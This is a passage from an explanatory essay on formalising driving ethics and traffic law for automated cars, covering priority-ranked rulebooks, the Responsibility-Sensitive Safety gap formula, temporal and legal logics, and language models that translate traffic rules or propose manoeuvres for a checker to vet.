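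- Tests show that the car behaves as the position requires.
- Somebody checks whether software updates, further learning or changes in traffic have undone it.

With such an argument, a developer can show that it chose a position openly, built it into the design and tested the result. The argument also gives a reviewer specific places to look for faults. A reviewer of Geisslinger and colleagues' simulations would probably reject the fourth claim for now, because cyclists' estimated risk fell but the harm they suffered in crashes did not clearly fall.

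The argument cannot show that the position is right. Menon and Alexander let developers declare selfish motives, such as avoiding damage to their reputation, because they want the real reasons on record. The second claim limits this somewhat, because Menon and Alexander expect selfish motives to be hard to justify under it. They left applying the method to a working case study for future work.

They also hope that publishing these choices will let people give informed consent to the risks they bear. A passenger who dislikes a car's published choices can take a different car, but a cyclist can't choose which cars overtake her. Publication helps her mainly if a regulator reads the choices and has the power to reject them.

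## Ranking rules that conflict: rulebooks

A planner that adds up weighted costs will accept an increase in one cost if the others fall enough. For some pairs of rules, people do not want that trade, however large the gain. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes two real manoeuvres in which a car left its lane, the first for a much better reason than the second. In Austin, a scooter rider fell into the road in front of a Waymo car, which swerved almost into the opposite side of the road to avoid a collision. Elsewhere, a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle and give its passengers a more comfortable ride.

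Engineers can use a rulebook to specify when a vehicle may break one rule to obey another. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority, each with a measure of how badly a path violates it. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes the method, which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, and used on the company's cars.

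### How a rulebook orders paths

In a rulebook, a rule is a function *r* that gives every path *x* a number *r*(*x*). Zero means the path complies fully, and a larger number means a worse violation. A "path" here includes the movements of everyone nearby, because whether the car hits somebody depends on them too. No path is forbidden, so if every option breaks some rule, the car takes the one that ranks best and avoids the deadlock that hard constraints can cause.

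The notation *r*′ > *r* means that rule *r*′ has priority over rule *r*. Two rules can also have equal rank, or no ranking between them. For example, in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), avoiding collisions has priority over using turn signals correctly, while protecting property and protecting animals are not ranked against each other.

The priorities among rules then determine an order among paths. Path *x* is at least as good as path *y*, written *x* ≲ *y*, if

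for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a rule *r*′ > *r* with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*).

Path *x* is at least as good as path *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, *x* does better on some more important rule. If the reverse does not also hold, *x* is strictly better. Censi and colleagues proved that a planner using this order cannot find that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When every rule has its own place in a single ranking, the top rule decides, and each lower rule matters only if the paths tie on all the rules above it.

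### A van blocking the lane

Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane, beside a solid line. On path A, the car waits 120 seconds for the van to leave. On path B, it crosses the line by 0.5 m for 3 seconds and passes the van with the required 1 m of clearance. On path C, it stays in its lane but passes with only 0.2 m of clearance. Assume that neither B nor C loses any time.

| Rule | Measure | A | B | C |
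|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Speed at impact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearance | Metres short of 1 m | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Line | Metres over the line × seconds | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Progress | Seconds of delay | 120 | 0 | 0 |

If the priorities are collision, clearance, line and progress, in that order, the car waits. All three paths tie on collision, C loses on clearance, and A then beats B on the line, so the two-minute delay does not affect the choice. If progress ranks above the line, B beats A and the car crosses the line.

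Now suppose that line and progress both rank below clearance but are not ranked against each other. Paths A and B differ only on these two rules, with A better on line and B better on progress. Line no longer has priority over progress, so A and B cannot be compared. Both still beat C, because clearance has priority over the rules on which C does better.

A weighted sum always gives an answer. Suppose the car gets 1 penalty point for each second of delay, 100 for each metre-second over the line and 500 for each missing metre of clearance. Waiting (path A) totals 120 points, crossing the line (B) 150 and squeezing past the van (C) 400, so the car waits. If the wait grew beyond 150 seconds, the car would cross the line, which seems sensible. But if steady oncoming traffic rules out B, the car squeezes past the van with 20 cm to spare once the expected wait passes 400 seconds, even though someone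 may be about to open a door. A higher weight on clearance only raises that threshold, whereas a rulebook that puts clearance above progress keeps the car waiting however long the delay.

A weighted sum can imitate a strict order if the planner only checks whether each rule is broken. Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2<sup>*m*</sup>, where *m* is the number of rules below it. For the four rules here, in the first order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking one rule always adds more to the sum than breaking all the rules below it. This doesn't work if the planner also measures how badly each rule is broken, because a long enough delay can then outweigh a violation of a higher rule.

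### Why some priorities stay open

Censi and colleagues left gaps in the order on purpose. They argue that national or global regulations should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate, rather than leaving them to engineers. Manufacturers could decide the rest. For example, a national rulebook might put the collision and clearance rules at the top and leave the line and progress rules unranked. One company's cars could then wait behind the van while another's crossed the line, and both would comply with the national rulebook.

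A planner still has to choose a path, so each developer eventually has to fill the gaps. Censi and colleagues allow three changes that preserve every strict preference already in the rulebook:

- **Adding a priority** between two unranked rules. They tested this with planning software for a Renault Zoe and a stationary vehicle ahead. With lane keeping above clearance, the planned path stayed in lane and passed close to the vehicle. With clearance first, it crossed the lane boundary. Waiting was not the best option in either case, because getting past the obstacle had the highest priority.
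- **Merging rules of equal rank**, for instance by adding them with weights. They did this for a lane change near a junction, where the car had to balance changing lanes too late against turning too sharply. Weights therefore survive in a rulebook, but only between rules that somebody has declared equally important.
- **Adding a rule at the bottom.** The new rule can only separate paths that tie on every existing rule.

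The last restriction matters because new traffic laws are often too important to rank at the bottom. Suppose a city bans waiting in front of a fire station, and engineers rank this rule above the line rule. If the van has stopped there, path B now beats path A instead of losing to it. Engineers who add a rule anywhere but the bottom therefore need to recheck earlier decisions. A wrong order can be dangerous even when each rule is reasonable, as when Waymo's cars gave keeping out of a school bus's way priority over waiting for it.

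*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) notes that any rulebook can be completed into a single ranking without contradicting the original. The best path under the completed ranking is also a best path under the original. A manufacturer that completes a regulator's rulebook this way therefore cannot override the regulator's priorities.

Filling the gaps by hand would be a lot of work. NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs. Censi and colleagues would sort the rules into about a dozen priority groups. Manas and colleagues describe another team's variant that makes every pair of rules comparable, which removes the gaps and the freedom they were meant to leave.

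Priorities near the top can also be controversial. In another test by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles, one in each lane, suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a crash. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding at-fault collisions came first, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. A company might want the second order because it keeps the car legally blameless, but a regulator should look at it closely because it leads to a harder impact.

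### How well a rulebook matches people's judgements

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested whether the public agreed with the priorities in a rulebook written at Motional, nuTonomy's successor. Censi and colleagues had not tested this for their own priorities. Helou's team created 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenes, then showed people videos of two different drives through the same scene and asked which was more reasonable. Sixty-five people made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs. All of them had reported at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and passed a test with easy pairs. The researchers used the judgements to score each drive, and treated the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the crowd's choice.

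Experts had written the rulebook's 14 rules and their priorities without seeing these data. The rulebook could not rank 118 pairs, mostly because the car had too little clearance on the left in one drive and on the right in the other. Its ranking matched the crowd's choice on 78.9% of the remaining pairs. The median viewer agreed with the crowd's choices 84.1% of the time, so a perfect score was not realistic.

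Many, but not all, of the disagreements were over close calls. Helou and colleagues filled the rulebook's gaps with a small decision tree trained on the data. The combination matched the crowd on 57% of pairs where the viewers were split 60–40 or closer, and on 87% of pairs where more than 90% of them agreed.

In one such case, the first drive passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, while the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 viewers preferred the second drive. The rulebook ranked it lower because staying on the correct side had strict priority over clearance on the right, so even a small violation of the higher rule outweighed a large violation of the lower one.

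Strict priority did better in a more serious case. The car hit a pedestrian in one drive and a vehicle in the other, and 29 of 34 viewers thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable. The rulebook gave the same ranking, but two models trained on the crowd's judgements ranked hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable. One of them, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was more accurate overall than the rulebook, at 82.3%. Developers could give collisions more weight in training, but a rulebook with pedestrian collisions at the top prevents this mistake whatever the data contain.

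The study covered only two small maps in sunny weather, without bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs. In some videos, it was unclear whether a collision had happened. None of the 14 rules concerned progress, so the results do not show whether people would want a car to wait behind the van or cross the line.

### Fitting priorities to the judgements

Helou and colleagues did not fit the priorities to the data, leaving that for later work. Chang and colleagues have since tried it with 19 rules. Because these rules could be ordered in more than 10<sup>35</sup> ways, the researchers sorted them into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, and ranked the groups. They tested five of the groups on the crowd's judgements, leaving out progress and comfort because of the limits of the data.

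Their algorithm starts with a default order and tries swapping each pair of groups. It keeps the swap that most improves agreement with the crowd, and stops when no swap helps. They fitted a separate order for each of the 92 scenes but always kept the safety-critical rules on top.

| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Helou and colleagues' rulebook, where it could rank the pair | 78.9% |
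| Chang and colleagues' default order | 80.9% |
| The same order with fitted thresholds, such as minimum clearances | 81.8% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
| Median viewer | 84.1% |
| Separate fitted order for each scene | 86.0% |

The last figure probably overstates how well the method works. With the safety-critical group fixed, the other four groups have 24 possible orders, and each scene has only about 18 pairs of drives. Picking the best of 24 orders for so few pairs would raise the score somewhat even if the differences between scenes were only noise. Chang and colleagues apparently scored each order on the same judgements they had used to choose it. A car on the road would also have to work out which order suits a new scene.

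Some changes to the order of rules are easy to justify in advance. Chang and colleagues suggest that an ambulance on duty could put progress above road compliance, and that a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. Other changes, fitted to viewers' judgments, may match those judgments in one scene but give the wrong result in another. In one scene, several pedestrians came close to the car. The default order favoured changing lanes to restore the clearance, but most viewers wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. The algorithm therefore ranked predictable driving above clearance, but the same order would also excuse a car that drove too close to pedestrians who were standing still. Chang and colleagues recognize this and suggest that the rules should take into account who caused a violation.

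A rule order fitted to viewers' choices is a learned norm, even though people wrote the rules in it. The viewers chose what looked reasonable, which is not always legal. If they do not mind speeding, the algorithm may move the speed limit down the list. As with written weights, though, a regulator can see that the speed limit has moved and object.

### When strict priority stops the car

The first order in the van example ranks the line above progress, so the car waits for as long as the van stays, even overnight, to avoid spending 3 seconds over the line. Ranking progress above the line solves this, but then the car will cross even when the van is about to leave and crossing saves only one second.

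Engineers can deal with both cases by changing the measure. Suppose the progress rule ranks above the line rule but counts only delay beyond 60 seconds. For a 30-second wait, A and B tie on progress, so the car waits to obey the line rule. For a 120-second wait, A violates the progress rule by 60 seconds, so the car crosses. After seeing the crowd forgive a slight move onto the wrong side of the road, Helou and colleagues similarly suggested that the planner could ignore violations of a higher rule below some threshold learned from data.

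Uncertainty makes thresholds almost unavoidable. No path has exactly zero risk of collision. Suppose waiting behind the van carries a risk of 1 in 10 million and crossing the line 3 in 10 million. If collision risk comes first and every difference counts, the car will always wait, and the lower rules will hardly ever matter. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule an acceptable level of risk *γ* and compares paths only by the excess

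*e* = max(*q* − *γ*, 0)

where *q* is the path's risk of breaking the rule. With *γ* at 1 in a million, both paths have an excess of zero and the lower rules decide. This works like the ceiling on acceptable risk in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, except that every rule has its own.

Each rule can also have its own way of measuring risk. Suppose the car keeps its full clearance in 99 of 100 forecasts and falls 0.8 m short in the other. The average shortfall is 0.008 m over all the forecasts, but 0.16 m over the worst five. An engineer who cares about rare, serious violations would use the second figure, which researchers call conditional value at risk.

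Finding the best path under such a rulebook can take too long for a moving car. Wongpiromsarn's algorithm can stop at any time and return the best option found so far, with a proven limit on how far it falls short of the optimum. She tested it on a simulated motorway merge with rules on collisions, braking by the car behind, following distance and comfort. The proof assumes that small changes in the car's plan change each risk by no more than a known amount. It also takes the risk estimates as given, without verifying them. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) proposes a controller for following a rulebook in real time.

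Thresholds bring back some of the arbitrariness that rulebooks were meant to reduce. If the threshold for collision risk is one in a million, a path with a risk of 0.9 in a million counts as no worse than one with 0.1 in a million, while a path with 1.1 in a million ranks below both. Someone also has to decide how low the risk to a cyclist must be before the passenger's time can affect the choice of path.

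### What the measures and inputs can hide

A priority list does not show how the planner measures each violation. Censi and colleagues give two measures for a speed limit of 45 km/h, the time spent above the limit and that time multiplied by the greatest excess speed. A car that drives at 46 km/h for 10 seconds scores 10 on both measures. A car that reaches 80 km/h during 2 seconds above the limit scores 2 on the first and 70 on the second, so its violation is the smaller of the two by the first measure and the larger by the second. Two companies could therefore publish the same priorities and still make opposite choices because they measure violations differently.

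Chang and colleagues measured how much such details matter. Their original rule required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. When they checked only the car's centre point, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 pairs, about 4%, and agreement with the crowd fell by two percentage points. When they changed how the rules sorted nearby vehicles into front, left and right, only 23 preferences changed, but a different rule decided the result in 251 pairs. A company that explained its car's choices by naming the deciding rule would have given different explanations for mostly the same choices.

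Testers can use a rulebook to judge any driving system, including an end-to-end one, because they need only the path it drives. Chang and colleagues ran a hand-written planner and a trained network through 227 simulated scenes, each with 30 variations. The two systems broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of runs, depending on the type of scene. With so many violations, testers need the rules' priorities to separate serious ones, such as a crash, from minor ones, such as drifting out of a lane.

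A car that ranks its rules correctly can still choose the wrong path if its input is wrong, as the violation on East Oltorf Street showed. If the car's sensors miss a motorcycle in the opposite lane, path B scores zero for collision, and a car that ranks making progress above staying behind the line will cross the line in front of the motorcycle. Wongpiromsarn's method can include sensor errors in its risk estimates, but only if engineers have a realistic model of how often the sensors miss a motorcycle.

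## From traffic law to formula: the safe-distance rule

A rulebook can put clearance above progress, but an engineer still has to decide how many metres the law requires behind another car. Germany's road traffic regulations generally require drivers to leave enough room to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. The closest Dutch rule requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken thinks existing technology can cope with that rule, unlike many other Dutch traffic rules.

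Neither rule specifies how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, how long the driver behind takes to react or how well the brakes work. Read literally, the Dutch rule would require drivers to treat the car ahead as stationary, since the road is clear only as far as its rear bumper. In practice people use rules of thumb such as the two-second interval, which don't account for brakes or road surface.

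Three researchers at Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). It expresses mathematically one interpretation of the "duty of care", the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The model has five principles: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. Intel (2019) later described RSS as a digital version of the "social contract" among careful drivers, a contract it considered too vague for software and nearly impossible to enforce.

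The researchers wanted a proof because they aimed for a death rate of one per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their estimate for human drivers. Confirming that rate by road testing would take an impractical number of miles, and the testing would have to start again after each change to the planning software.

### Deriving the minimum gap

Take two cars in a single lane, with the rear car travelling at speed *v*<sub>r</sub> and the front car at *v*<sub>f</sub>. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, *b*<sub>f</sub>. The rear car takes a response time *ρ* to react, and it may be accelerating at a rate *a* until then. During the response time it covers

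*v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*<sup>2</sup>

and reaches a speed of *v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*<sub>r</sub>, which takes up to another

(*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)<sup>2</sup> / 2*b*<sub>r</sub>

before it stops. Meanwhile the front car travels *v*<sub>f</sub><sup>2</sup> / 2*b*<sub>f</sub> before stopping, and the rear car can use that stretch of road too. The minimum gap is therefore

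*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*<sup>2</sup> + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)<sup>2</sup> / 2*b*<sub>r</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub><sup>2</sup> / 2*b*<sub>f</sub>

or zero if the result is negative.

The safe-distance rule compares only the places where the cars stop, although they could also collide before then. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the model for logicians, explains why this is enough. The front car brakes harder than the rear car, so once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

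In this example, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, so it covers 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s before it brakes. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 124.0 m to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 m, so the minimum gap is about 83 m. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance drops to 82.7 m and the minimum gap to about 42 m.

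### Choosing the parameters

The two-second rule gives 60 m at this speed, which matches the formula if the rear car brakes at about 4.9 m/s². RSS requires someone to choose this braking rate openly, whereas drivers who follow a rule of thumb have in effect accepted one without knowing it.

The braking rate a developer assumes for the rear car affects how bad a crash could be. Suppose a developer assumes 6 m/s² and sets the gap at 42 m, but the rear car's brakes have overheated and deliver only 4 m/s². If the front car brakes as hard as the formula allows for, the rear car will hit it at about 65 km/h.

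More cautious assumptions also reduce how many cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum distance, a lane carries about 2,300 cars an hour with the 42 m gap but about 1,220 with the 83 m gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that assuming ever harder braking by the front car eventually means treating it as stationary. In the example, that would require a gap of 139 m. They want regulators to set the values, possibly with different ones for robots and humans, or for wet and icy roads.

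Too much caution can also be illegal. Prakken describes a Google test car that police stopped in California for holding up a queue at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. Dutch law forbids both endangering and impeding other traffic, so a regulator who chose the parameters would have to weigh these two duties against each other.

### What the proof guarantees

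A car that keeps the minimum gap can still lose it, for example when the car ahead slows down. RSS defines the situation as dangerous from that moment and requires a "proper response". The rear car must not accelerate faster than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b*<sub>r</sub> or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this response prevents rear-end collisions. Each dangerous period begins from a safe gap and ends with either a safe gap or the rear car stopped, and no collision can happen in between.

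Similar rules cover sideways gaps, oncoming cars and junctions. The car works out its response to every other vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit. This keeps the calculation short, but it works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

More recently, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the same result by proving, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that following another car under RSS is collision-free. It then converts the model into Python code through steps that preserve the proof, so researchers can run the code in simulation. If they start from an unproven model and the simulated cars crash, the crash reveals a fault in the model itself.

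If every road user obeyed RSS and stayed within its assumptions, there would be no collisions. On real roads, RSS guarantees only that a car obeying it will not cause a collision through its own driving decisions. The car could still be hit if, for example, it were in the middle lane of a motorway and the vehicles on all sides closed in on it. But the fifth principle requires it to swerve or brake for someone else's mistake when it can do so safely, even if it has right of way.

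The guarantee also depends on the sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately and propose that at least two independent systems detect every object. If each system missed an object once in about 30,000 hours, and they failed independently, both would miss it together about once in a billion hours. Developers could then test each system on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of billions. But heavy rain or low sun may affect two sensors at the same time, and multiplying their failure rates then makes the car look much safer than it is.

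### Blame in the model and in court

Hasuo argues that the principles can settle who is liable after a crash, because the road user who broke them is at fault. A manufacturer whose car obeyed them would not be at fault, which would remove an uncertainty that discourages companies from deploying automated cars.

The owner of an automated car that obeys every RSS rule could still have to pay damages after an accident. In the Netherlands, according to Prakken, the owner of a motor vehicle that hits a pedestrian or cyclist must pay unless the accident was due to force majeure, meaning circumstances beyond the driver's control. Courts seldom accept this defence. Neither a technical defect nor a young child carelessly running into the road counts. When two motor vehicles collide, only a "perfect driver" escapes liability entirely.

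Assigning blame inside the model is also complicated. An investigator has to find the moment when the gap became unsafe and check who failed to respond. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) shows that this moment may differ between the two cars once the model includes delays. It isn't obvious that every accident has such a moment, so this needs a separate proof.

### A missing case and icy roads

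Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can give too small a gap when the rear car has the better brakes. If both cars again travel at 30 m/s, but the front car brakes at only 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², the formula gives a negative number, so the minimum gap is zero. But the rear car gains 0.9 m on the front car before it reacts and another 1.5 m before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of about 2.4 m. The original proof remains valid because it assumes that the front car brakes harder. If a developer used the formula without checking that assumption, the car could crash. Koopman and colleagues added a term for this case.

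They also calculated gaps for different road surfaces, with both cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a response time of half a second. These are the results when the front car can brake at 0.7 to 1.0 *g*, where 1 *g* is 9.8 m/s²:

| Braking available to the rear car | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 *g* | 40.5 m |
| 0.4–0.5 *g* | 70.3 m |
| 0.1–0.3 *g* | 338.2 m |
| 0.05–0.1 *g* | 695.3 m |

The last row describes a car on ice behind one with good grip, which can happen when the front car's tyres follow a cleared track and the rear car's do not. A car that always allowed for this would leave too large a gap to be practical in summer. There is also no certain upper limit on how hard the front car can brake. Most cars cannot brake harder than 1 *g*, but some owners fit better tyres and brakes, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could manage.

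Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as flat dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and proving a safe gap for each. The car then estimates which set it is in. If the temperature is near freezing and there is a bridge ahead, the car switches to a cautious set before it detects any ice. This seems a sensible way to divide the problem, though the proof holds only within each set. It does not cover the hardest question, whether the car has chosen the right set, which remains a matter of probability.

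Intel funded this study and employed Weast, so the correction came partly from the owner of RSS. Mobileye's chief executive had welcomed criticism from the beginning. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) wrote that the company meant RSS to raise questions and start a discussion among industry groups, car makers and regulators.

Mobileye has used RSS in its own test fleet. People have also promoted the model in standards bodies, and Hasuo considers the work on IEEE 2846 particularly notable. That standard, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model must make about other road users, including how hard they may brake, but does not fix the values. Developers and regulators therefore still have to choose between safe distances such as 42 m and 83 m.

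### Writing rules about time

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects instead that RSS states its rules as equations of motion and not in a logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences, such as whether two duties ever conflict. The paper restates RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In this version, a car has a duty to avoid aggressive driving and is permitted to drive assertively.

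Other researchers use temporal logic, because many traffic rules concern the order and timing of events. Manas and colleagues describe how Maierhofer, Althoff and others translated motorway rules from German law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, including those on safe distance and overtaking. They later did the same for rules on right of way and traffic lights at city junctions. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the method for the motorway rules, which is to extract a rule from the legal text, make it concrete, define the basic facts it mentions and combine those facts in a formula.

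The safe-distance rule needs this treatment because of cut-ins. When another car moves into the gap, the car behind is suddenly too close through no fault of its own, and needs time to drop back. One simple version of the rule, with a limit of three seconds, is

G(cut_in → F<sub>[0,3]</sub> safe_gap)

where G means "always" and F<sub>[0,3]</sub> means "at some point in the next three seconds". However, a car could satisfy this by restoring the gap for an instant and then closing up again. A better version suspends the ordinary duty for three seconds and then brings it back:

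G((car_ahead ∧ ¬P<sub>[0,3]</sub> cut_in) → safe_gap)

Here P<sub>[0,3]</sub> means "at some point in the last three seconds", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula requires a safe gap to any car ahead that has not just cut in.

Three seconds of gentle braking can be enough to restore a safe distance. Suppose a car cuts in 20 m ahead while both cars are doing 30 m/s, and the rear car needs a gap of 42 m. If the rear car slows at 1.5 m/s² for three seconds, the gap grows to about 27 m. The rear car is then travelling at 25.5 m/s and needs only about 18 m. But the gap is too small for most of those three seconds. If the front car braked hard at once, the cars could collide even though the rear car had not broken the rule. Under RSS, the driver who cut in recklessly would be at fault.

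Some temporal logics also measure how well a car complies. If the gap is 50 m, the result is +8 when the required distance is 42 m and −33 when it is 83 m. Manas and colleagues consider such margins useful for legal terms like "sufficient" distance. A program can calculate these margins for any recorded journey, including one with a human driver.

The number of human violations counted this way depends heavily on the formula's parameters. A driver who keeps two seconds behind the next car at 30 m/s leaves 60 m. She complies if the formula uses 6 m/s² for her braking rate, but violates the rule if it uses 4 m/s². Speeding statistics do not have this problem, because the limit is posted. Researchers who report violation rates for a safe-distance formula therefore need to publish the braking rates, response time and cut-in allowance they used. Otherwise, a developer could choose strict values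 to make human drivers look worse than the company's cars.

### What resists translation

Prakken thinks most Dutch traffic rules are fairly easy to write in logic, because drivers need clear instructions and the rules rarely depend on anyone's state of mind. Exceptions are manageable too. For example, one article requires drivers to keep as far right as possible, another lifts this duty in motorway traffic jams, and a third requires them to follow a police officer's directions. A programmer can either record which article has priority or write every exception into the rule itself, as in "keep right unless there is a motorway traffic jam or an officer directs otherwise". The second method makes it easier to link each of a car's actions to the exact rule it follows.

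Traffic law resolves many conflicts between its own rules. For example, a driver must not block a junction but must stop there if an officer orders it, and another article gives the officer's order priority. The statutes did not resolve one conflict. Drivers carrying out special manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or pulling out of an entrance, must give way to all other traffic, which can contradict the ordinary priority rules. The Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2002 that the duty on special manoeuvres prevails, which an engineer who had read only the legislation would not know.

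Vague legal terms are harder to turn into formulas. At an amber light, Dutch drivers must stop unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 31 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s² and about 23 m at 6 m/s². A car 27 m from the light would therefore have to stop if braking at 6 m/s² counts as reasonable, but could drive on if the limit is 4 m/s². Prakken suggests that industry and government agree on such values, perhaps with help from insurers' internal guidelines on liability. He notes that a car can comply without a complete definition of the term, as long as its policy stays within the term's meaning.

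The general ban on causing danger or impeding traffic is harder to formalize. It creates an unwritten exception to every other rule, and nobody can list in advance all the situations in which obeying a rule would be dangerous. Court decisions offer little help, because a machine would need many consistent cases decided on a known set of factors to learn from them, and Prakken finds Dutch accident cases too few and too varied. Developers who train a car on driving data still need a formal version of the law to test the result against.

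Researchers elsewhere have tried logics that let exceptions override general rules. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes how a team encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in such a logic, simulated overtaking manoeuvres, and asked experts whether the system's conclusions were right.

*A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, 2025) encodes parts of the UK Highway Code, which mixes legal obligations, such as stopping at a red light, with advice on what drivers "should" do. Most of its rules are not binding in themselves, but courts may consider them when deciding who was to blame. Sartor and Wyner write the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that people can read and that translates into the programming language Prolog. Before entering a junction, the car queries the program to check whether the rules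 allow it.

The system allows for justified violations. A camera can detect that a car has passed a red light, but not the reason. The car therefore sends a description of the situation to a separate program, the "validator", which determines whether the violation was justified, for example because the car was making room for an ambulance. The car loses points for unjustified violations and becomes less likely to break rules as its points run out.

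The validator is useful because engineers do not have to foresee every excuse. The points system is more questionable. Sartor and Wyner give the example of a car that might speed when the vehicles around it are speeding, if that helps it arrive on time. With plenty of points left, such a car would speed whenever the benefit was worth the points, and the written limit would influence it little more than the habits of nearby drivers.

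### Translating rules with a language model

This encoding takes experts a long time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Zin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 20 rules from German court decisions interpreting the solid white line on roads. The researchers had translated the rules into English.

They compared three methods. In the first, the model turned each rule directly into Prolog after seeing 19 examples. The second was the same except that people had first rewritten the rules in an approximation of Logical English. In the third, the model saw no examples but had to work in stages: identify who may or must do what, describe the road scene, including facts left implicit in the rule, write the logic, and present the result with an explanation.

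| Method | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| Direct translation | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Translation from near-Logical English | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Working in stages | 15 of 20 (75%) |

People checked each translation and marked it correct only if the program ran and was faithful to the original rule, so a partly correct translation counted as an error. With only 20 rules, the differences between the methods are uncertain. A score of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 53% to 89%.

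Some errors were small and easy to miss. For a rule about lanes for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, direct translation produced "and" instead of "or". A program with that mistake runs normally but applies the ban to the wrong lanes. Other errors involved the reasons behind a rule. One rule forbids drivers to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. All three methods failed on it because none represented the connection between the narrow lane and the ban.

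All three methods also failed on two rules that do not simply tell a driver what to do. One is that crossing the line does not in itself violate the separate ban on overtaking. The other is that a pedestrian crossing the road may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. For each of the remaining 17 rules, at least one method was right, but no method was right on all 17. Running several methods and sending disagreements to a lawyer would catch many errors, but not those that all the methods share.

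The model also handled timing and vague terms poorly. It tended to turn instructions such as "stop until the light turns green" into permanent bans, partly because Prolog has no built-in way to express time. When a rule mentioned a safe distance, the model often wrote a condition called "safe_distance" without giving it a value. Zin and colleagues conclude that a model cannot supply such thresholds without outside data or a policy decision, and that experts must still check its work. An engineer using the translation would have to add a formula such as the one from RSS and choose its braking rates.

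## Checking a language model's driving decisions against formal rules

Engineers who have written a traffic rule as a formula can use it to check decisions from software they do not fully trust, such as a language model. Language models can read a description of a traffic scene and suggest a sensible manoeuvre, but they sometimes invent facts and are poor at judging how quickly a car can stop. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes a system called SanDRA in which a language model proposes manoeuvres and a separate program rejects any that it finds unsafe or illegal.

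### One decision, step by step

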